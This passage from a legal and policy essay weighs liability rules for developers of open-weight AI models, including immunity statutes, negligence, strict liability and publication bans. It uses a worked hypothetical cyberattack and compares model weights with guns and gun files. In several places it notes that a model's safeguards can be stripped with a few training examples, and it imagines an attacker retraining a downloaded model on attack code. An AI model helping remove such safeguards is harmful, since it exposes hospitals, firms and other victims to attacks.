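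The difficulty is deciding what an open developer must do to qualify. Arnold wants safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Gomes cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. If the safe harbor required lasting safeguards, few developers of powerful open models could qualify, and the rule might work much like a ban. A testing requirement would be easier to meet, but it would protect the public only if developers held back models that failed.

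### The administration's reliance on existing law

The Trump administration has supported holding AI developers liable, but without a new statute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On October 9, the administration's AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but specified no penalty. PLCAA's supporters took nearly the opposite view on guns, preferring legislatures to courts.

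Relying on existing law lets judges respond to actual injuries instead of guessing at future ones. But legal experts told Eastland that the law may be too weak. They also said that few precedents show how careful developers must be or how courts should divide responsibility between developers and users. If judges treat AI developers as they treated gun makers before PLCAA, the administration's approach could leave most victims of misuse without compensation, even though no one has granted developers immunity.

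Congress could also give developers immunity indirectly, by overriding state law. In June 2026 Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, released a draft that would displace state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The senators also discussed overriding state AI laws in their September talks. If a court read such a provision to cover judge-made tort law as well as statutes, victims could lose their negligence claims without gaining a federal claim. Arnold recommended preventing this with a savings clause, which would state that the federal law leaves existing state remedies in place.

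Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and AI companies' liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Supporters of the current federal immunity and liability bills will have to reintroduce them, and President Trump could veto whatever passes.

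## How an open-weight release would fare under each rule

None of the proposed immunity laws for AI developers has passed, so ordinary tort law applies when a stranger misuses a published model. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, a developer could plausibly be liable today if it released a model without reasonable safeguards, or without checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal then used the model to cause damage that he could not have caused without it. The industry's own warnings would help victims, because a company that has publicly predicted AI-assisted hacking will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

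Giving the model away does not change this. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, the law professor Bryan Choi argues that people wrongly assume open-source developers are immune. He traces the idea to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from tort suits. Software companies usually disclaim all liability in the terms their users accept, as Dean Ball explains in an earlier Hyperdimensional essay, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. But a license offers little protection against victims who never accepted its terms, such as a hospital whose computers a stranger attacks using the model.

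### Does products liability cover a free download?

Products liability, the branch of tort law for defective goods, is less certain to apply. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, although a federal judge in Florida held in 2025 that a chatbot did. Even if weights are a product, this law covers only those who sell or commercially distribute them. Ramakrishnan thinks it might cover a company that gives weights away to attract business, but almost certainly not a publisher with no commercial motive. If such a publisher never tested whether its model encourages self-harm, and a teenager downloaded the model and followed its advice, the family could sue for negligence but almost certainly not for a defective product.

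Courts could extend products liability to noncommercial releases, but Ramakrishnan warns that a hobbyist who built the free model into a free app might then have to pay too, because everyone in a defective product's chain of distribution can be liable.

The law professor Catherine Sharkey, in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has more confidence in this body of law. She would treat AI as a product because it can do harm on a massive scale. She also relies on a Supreme Court case in which a company made turbines without asbestos and another manufacturer later added asbestos parts. The Court held that the turbine maker could be liable for failing to warn workers. Sharkey reasons that a developer may likewise remain responsible after someone else modifies its model.

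The analogy works better for accidents than for crimes. A worker who learns about asbestos can put on a mask, but a warning that a model is good at hacking might attract a criminal. Sharkey also suggests that a developer may have to add safeguards once it learns of dangerous modifications, but a developer that has published its weights can add them only to its next model.

### Strict liability, no liability and negligence

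Some people in the industry think that the developer of a general-purpose model should not be liable. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in 2024 that liability should apply only to specific applications that meet particular customers' needs. This makes sense in some cases, such as one Ramakrishnan imagines in which a developer supplies weights to a university, whose staff carelessly retrain the model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient gets a wrong diagnosis, the university may have to pay, but the developer should not have to unless it had reason to expect carelessness.

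Ramakrishnan nonetheless calls a complete exemption "indefensible". Ng's rule assumes a responsible business stands between the model and the victim. A criminal who downloads weights has no customers and probably little money, so victims would have nobody worth suing, even if the developer had ignored obvious signs of danger.

Strict liability for all misuse would make developers too cautious, because they would have to pay for all the harm their models do while capturing only part of the benefit. Suppose people ask a model about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an accurate answer to hurt himself, it would train the model to refuse to answer worried parents too. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if providing the information was unjustified.

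Defenders of strict liability reply that the government can subsidize useful AI separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not remove the incentive to suppress a particular answer that is useful but risky.

Negligence is more flexible. Judges can require great care before the release of a model that can attack a power grid, and can rule that developers owe no duty over a model that only helps people write email. Ramakrishnan does not specify how much liability developers should face for misuse, and he accepts that courts may strike the wrong balance. This can matter a great deal to victims, since judges in the gun cases used the same flexibility to dismiss many of their claims.

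In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence is too narrow a standard. If a driver hits someone with an SUV, a court will ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or should have made the trip. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a developer ran the standard tests but not whether it should have released the model. Because even the best safety methods now known may not be good enough, he would make developers of advanced AI strictly liable, as people who use dynamite or keep tigers are.

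Ramakrishnan replies that negligence can cover the decision to release. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also thinks society would not tolerate a company that released a dangerous AI model and then said nobody could have predicted its behavior, even though it accepts unnecessary car trips.

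His answer is more convincing when a model goes wrong by itself than when a criminal misuses it. After misuse, the developer can argue that a stranger committed the crime and that many people use the model lawfully. Gun makers often succeeded with these arguments, so Weil's worry has some basis.

His remedy also faces a legal obstacle, because an activity in common use cannot be abnormally dangerous under the Restatement (Third), and Ramakrishnan expects powerful models to become common. A legislature could ignore that rule and impose strict liability only for dangerous abilities, but it would have to say which ones count. The ability to attack a water system unaided probably would count. The ability to find flaws in sophisticated code is harder to classify, since defenders need it too.

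*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to the scholar Kevin Frazier, who considers it premature to rely on tort law while norms for AI are still forming. That objection is stronger against negligence than against strict liability, because a jury cannot easily compare a developer with its careful competitors if nobody agrees on what a careful open release looks like.

### A $2 billion attack

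In a hypothetical case, a company with $300 million in assets publishes the weights of a capable model to attract customers to its paid hosting service. A stranger downloads them, strips out the safeguards and trains the model further on attack code. He then uses it to destroy computers and equipment at hospitals and factories, causing $2 billion in losses. Before release, the chance of such an attack was 1 percent, and the victims of one would have a 20 percent chance of winning in court.

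The expected harm is the chance of an attack multiplied by the loss:

0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million.

The company cannot pay more than it has, so its expected liability is:

0.01 × 0.20 × $300 million = $0.6 million.

The company therefore expects to pay only 3 percent of the harm that its release makes likely.

Suppose the company had skipped a $5 million program of testing and data filtering that would have halved the chance of an attack. The program would have reduced the expected harm by $10 million, twice its cost, so a jury could reasonably find that skipping it was careless. But the victims would first need a judge to accept that the company owed them a duty of care.

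Plaintiffs would also have to prove causation, which open release makes harder. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record what users ask it to do, but it has no records from a downloaded copy. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive to choose the riskier kind of release. Negligence partly offsets that incentive, because a developer that publishes without a good reason risks looking careless, but strict liability has no such offset.

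Even if the victims identified the model, the company would say that the stranger had added the hacking ability himself, so filtering the data would have made no difference. Judges sometimes make it easier for plaintiffs to prove causation. In a 1998 case, Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act was careless because it made a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident then happened, a jury could infer that the carelessness had caused it. This reasoning is less useful when the victims do not know whose model the attacker used.

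If the victims won, they would recover at most 15 cents for each dollar they lost. Before release, the $5 million program could save the company no more than $0.6 million in expected damages, so a company that considered only damages would skip it. It might still pay for the program to protect its reputation or avoid legal fees. But test results showing that the company knew of the danger could lead a jury to award punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct.

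Strict liability would raise the company's expected liability, but only to $3 million even if every suit succeeded. Ramakrishnan emphasizes another weakness of strict liability. It would give the company no reason to choose a release that risked a $2 billion attack over a more profitable one that risked a $10 billion attack, because either attack would bankrupt it. Negligence would give it some reason, because a jury might excuse a company that had been careful, but on these figures that reason is worth at most $0.6 million. Strict liability provides a stronger incentive for precautions that make an attack less likely, since halving the chance would cut the company's expected liability by $1.5 million.

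Weil would solve the bankruptcy problem by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been catastrophes. This company's expected damages would equal the expected harm only if there were about six such near misses for every full-scale attack, the victims won every suit, and each award took everything the company owned. Weil acknowledges that his approach works only if near misses are much more common than disasters.

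### The same attack under an immunity statute

If Congress had passed a version of PLCAA for AI models, a judge would probably dismiss the victims' negligence claim before they saw the company's test records. The exception for defective products would not help the victims, because the law would treat the stranger's deliberate crime as the sole proximate cause.

The victims would have to show that the company had knowingly broken a law on selling or marketing models. California and New York require frontier developers to disclose their precautions against serious misuse, and knowingly violating those laws might qualify. But the laws might not cover a company of this size, and a court might decide that a free download is neither a sale nor marketing.

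Immunity would reduce the company's expected liability from $0.6 million to nothing and spare it most of its legal fees. The expected harm would stay at $20 million unless the company became less careful. The attacker would still be liable and open to prosecution, and the government could still regulate the company. Victims would lose little compensation on average, because they could expect little under tort law even without immunity.

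That result depends heavily on the company's assets. If it had $3 billion, it could pay for the whole loss:

| Expected damages | Company with $300 million | Company with $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **Negligence, with a 20 percent chance of success** | $0.6 million | $4 million |
| **Strict liability, if every suit succeeds** | $3 million | $20 million |
| **PLCAA-style immunity, if no exception applies** | $0 | $0 |

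Under negligence, immunity is worth nearly seven times as much to the richer company. It also removes much more of that company's incentive for care, because $4 million is close to the cost of the safety program. Immunity could therefore help the largest developers most, although supporters defend it as a way to help small open developers. One possible exception is legal fees, which a small company may find harder to pay.

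### The same attack under a conditional shield

Under a conditional shield, the company would receive immunity if it ran the $5 million program and passed an outside audit. The program would cut the expected harm to $10 million. But a company with $300 million would probably decline, because it would be spending $5 million to avoid $0.6 million in expected damages. The richer company might accept, because its $4 million in expected damages plus its likely legal fees could exceed the program's price. If the law made developers strictly liable by default, the richer company would have a clear reason to accept, since immunity would spare it $20 million in expected damages.

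Ball's earlier essay describes a version in which a company earns protection by following the industry's best practices. A company with an unusual approach to safety could ignore those practices and rely on insurance. Ball concedes that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent extreme disasters, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such costs.

Legislators could make insurance a condition of the shield. If the company had to carry $2 billion in coverage that paid victims without proof of fault, the premium would have to reflect the full $20 million expected harm. Halving the risk could then cut the premium by about $10 million, enough to justify the safety program. The premium would be hard to set because, as Ball notes, nobody has good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risks. A published model can also cause harm for as long as people keep copies, so a one-year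 policy would not be enough.

### The same attack under a publication ban

If the company obeyed a ban, the stranger could not download its model. The public would avoid all $20 million in expected harm, as long as he had no good substitute. Nobody would have to trace an attack to a model or worry whether the company could pay.

Lawful users would bear the cost of a ban. Suppose open release was worth $15 million more to them than access through the company's servers. A ban would then do more good than harm if it prevented the full $20 million in damage from attacks, but not if half of the potential attackers would use another model, because it would prevent only $10 million. It could also face the First Amendment objections discussed earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that officials in Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided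 against it.

The company could raise the same point about substitutes in a negligence suit. If the stranger could have carried out the same attack with someone else's model, the company's release arguably made no difference. The strength of both arguments depends on what else he could have downloaded.

### What open models can do now

Open models have become useful for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's models profitable. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, reports that closed models can do tasks that take a person eight to twelve hours, and estimates that open models reach the same level about four months later.

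Other estimates of the gap are similar. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on December 3 and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

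The gap may be larger than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers can prepare their models for questions they have already seen. These comparisons also leave out the stronger models that companies use internally but have not released.

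Hacking ability matters most in the invented case. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best open models to be four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a similar estimate for GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities.

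If the pattern continues, an attacker who wants the hacking ability of the best closed model must therefore wait about half a year for an open equivalent. Software companies can use that time to find and fix flaws. The delay also means that the first developer to publish a model at a new level of ability helps attackers much more than the tenth does, because attackers could not download an equivalent before.

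By Raschka's figures, the best American open model is weaker than a Chinese one that anybody can download. A ban on American publishers alone would therefore currently do little to limit what a determined attacker could get. It would matter more if an American company were about to publish the strongest open model. Gomes argues more generally that no single country can contain open models by restricting them.

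### Comparing weights with guns and gun files

A gun maker gives up control of a pistol after shipping it but can still announce a recall, and the police can destroy the pistol if they find it. Destroying one copy of a gun file or a model's weights, however, leaves the other copies intact. Legal duties that begin after a sale, such as warning customers or repairing a defect, therefore do less good for weights.

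Weights are also like gun files in how people modify them. Criminals need a thousand illegal switches to convert a thousand Glocks, but one person can strip the safeguards from a model and post the result for everyone else. Closed models are also vulnerable. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can cut off a customer who does this.

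A licensed gun dealer meets the buyer, runs a background check and can refuse a suspicious sale. Open-weight developers usually don't know who downloads their models, so a claim that they carelessly supplied a dangerous person would rarely succeed. Developers could screen people before the first download, as Defense Distributed does with gun files, but anyone who passed could repost the weights, just as they could repost a gun file.

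A developer that wants lasting control over who uses its model has to keep the weights off the open internet. It can still give them to selected researchers and let everyone else use the model through its servers. This kind of arrangement supports Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma's (2026) objection to treating AI models as simply open or closed.

Weights have a wider range of lawful uses than guns or gun files. People use guns for hunting, sport and self-defense, and they use gun files mainly to make guns. A general-purpose model can do tasks as different as translating a contract and debugging a payroll program. The Maryland court's argument that cheap handguns had little use except crime would therefore fail against most models. It might work against a version trained specifically to break into computers and advertised to criminals.

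Weil also notes that nobody knows how to make a gun that people can use to defend a home but not to commit a murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards that block harmful uses and allow good ones. This is a good reason to expect more of AI developers than of gun makers, but it applies mainly to closed models. If users can remove a published model's safeguards, the model is more like a gun, because they can use the same abilities for good or bad purposes. Developers can still try to keep some dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data.

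Both comparisons also fail on the possible scale of harm. A gunman can kill dozens of people, but each gun can be in only one place. A gun file can produce many guns, but someone has to print and fire each one. One person with a capable model might damage thousands of computers in a day. This strengthens the case for precautions but may weaken a suit for damages, and a developer could escape liability partly because its model had hurt so many people. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability because it would be enormous or indeterminate, as New York's highest court did when it rejected a broad duty for gun makers.

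Both guns and models can also protect people. A homeowner who uses a gun to stop an intruder mostly protects one household, while a programmer who uses a model to find a flaw in a popular program can protect everyone who installs the fix. In this respect, weights are more like a published security tool than a gun or a gun file. Ramakrishnan argues that once many attackers have powerful models, publishing another one may help defenders more than attackers. He cites a U.S. government agency's view that security experts generally think publishing security tools does more good than harm.

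It is still unclear whether the same is true of AI models. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch and persuade users to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched computer. A developer can also let defenders use a new model before anyone else, as Anthropic has done. This provides some of the benefit of publication without giving attackers the weights, but it excludes any defender the developer has not chosen.

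A criminal who cannot get one company's pistol can usually get another's, and many websites offer gun files. But when a developer first publishes the weights of a model at a new level of ability, attackers may have no substitute for months, because few companies can train such a model. After several developers have published equally capable models, weights become more like gun files. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, predicted that open Chinese models would match his company's newest hacking model within a year and a half. If the lag that Barry measured holds, they will do so much sooner.

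Congress relied on the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms when it passed PLCAA, but the Constitution protects no comparable right to own an AI model. A developer's best constitutional argument is that publishing weights is speech, which makes weights more like gun files than guns. That argument could help the developer challenge a publication ban, but it gives Congress much less reason to block suits by people who say the developer carelessly skipped its safety tests.
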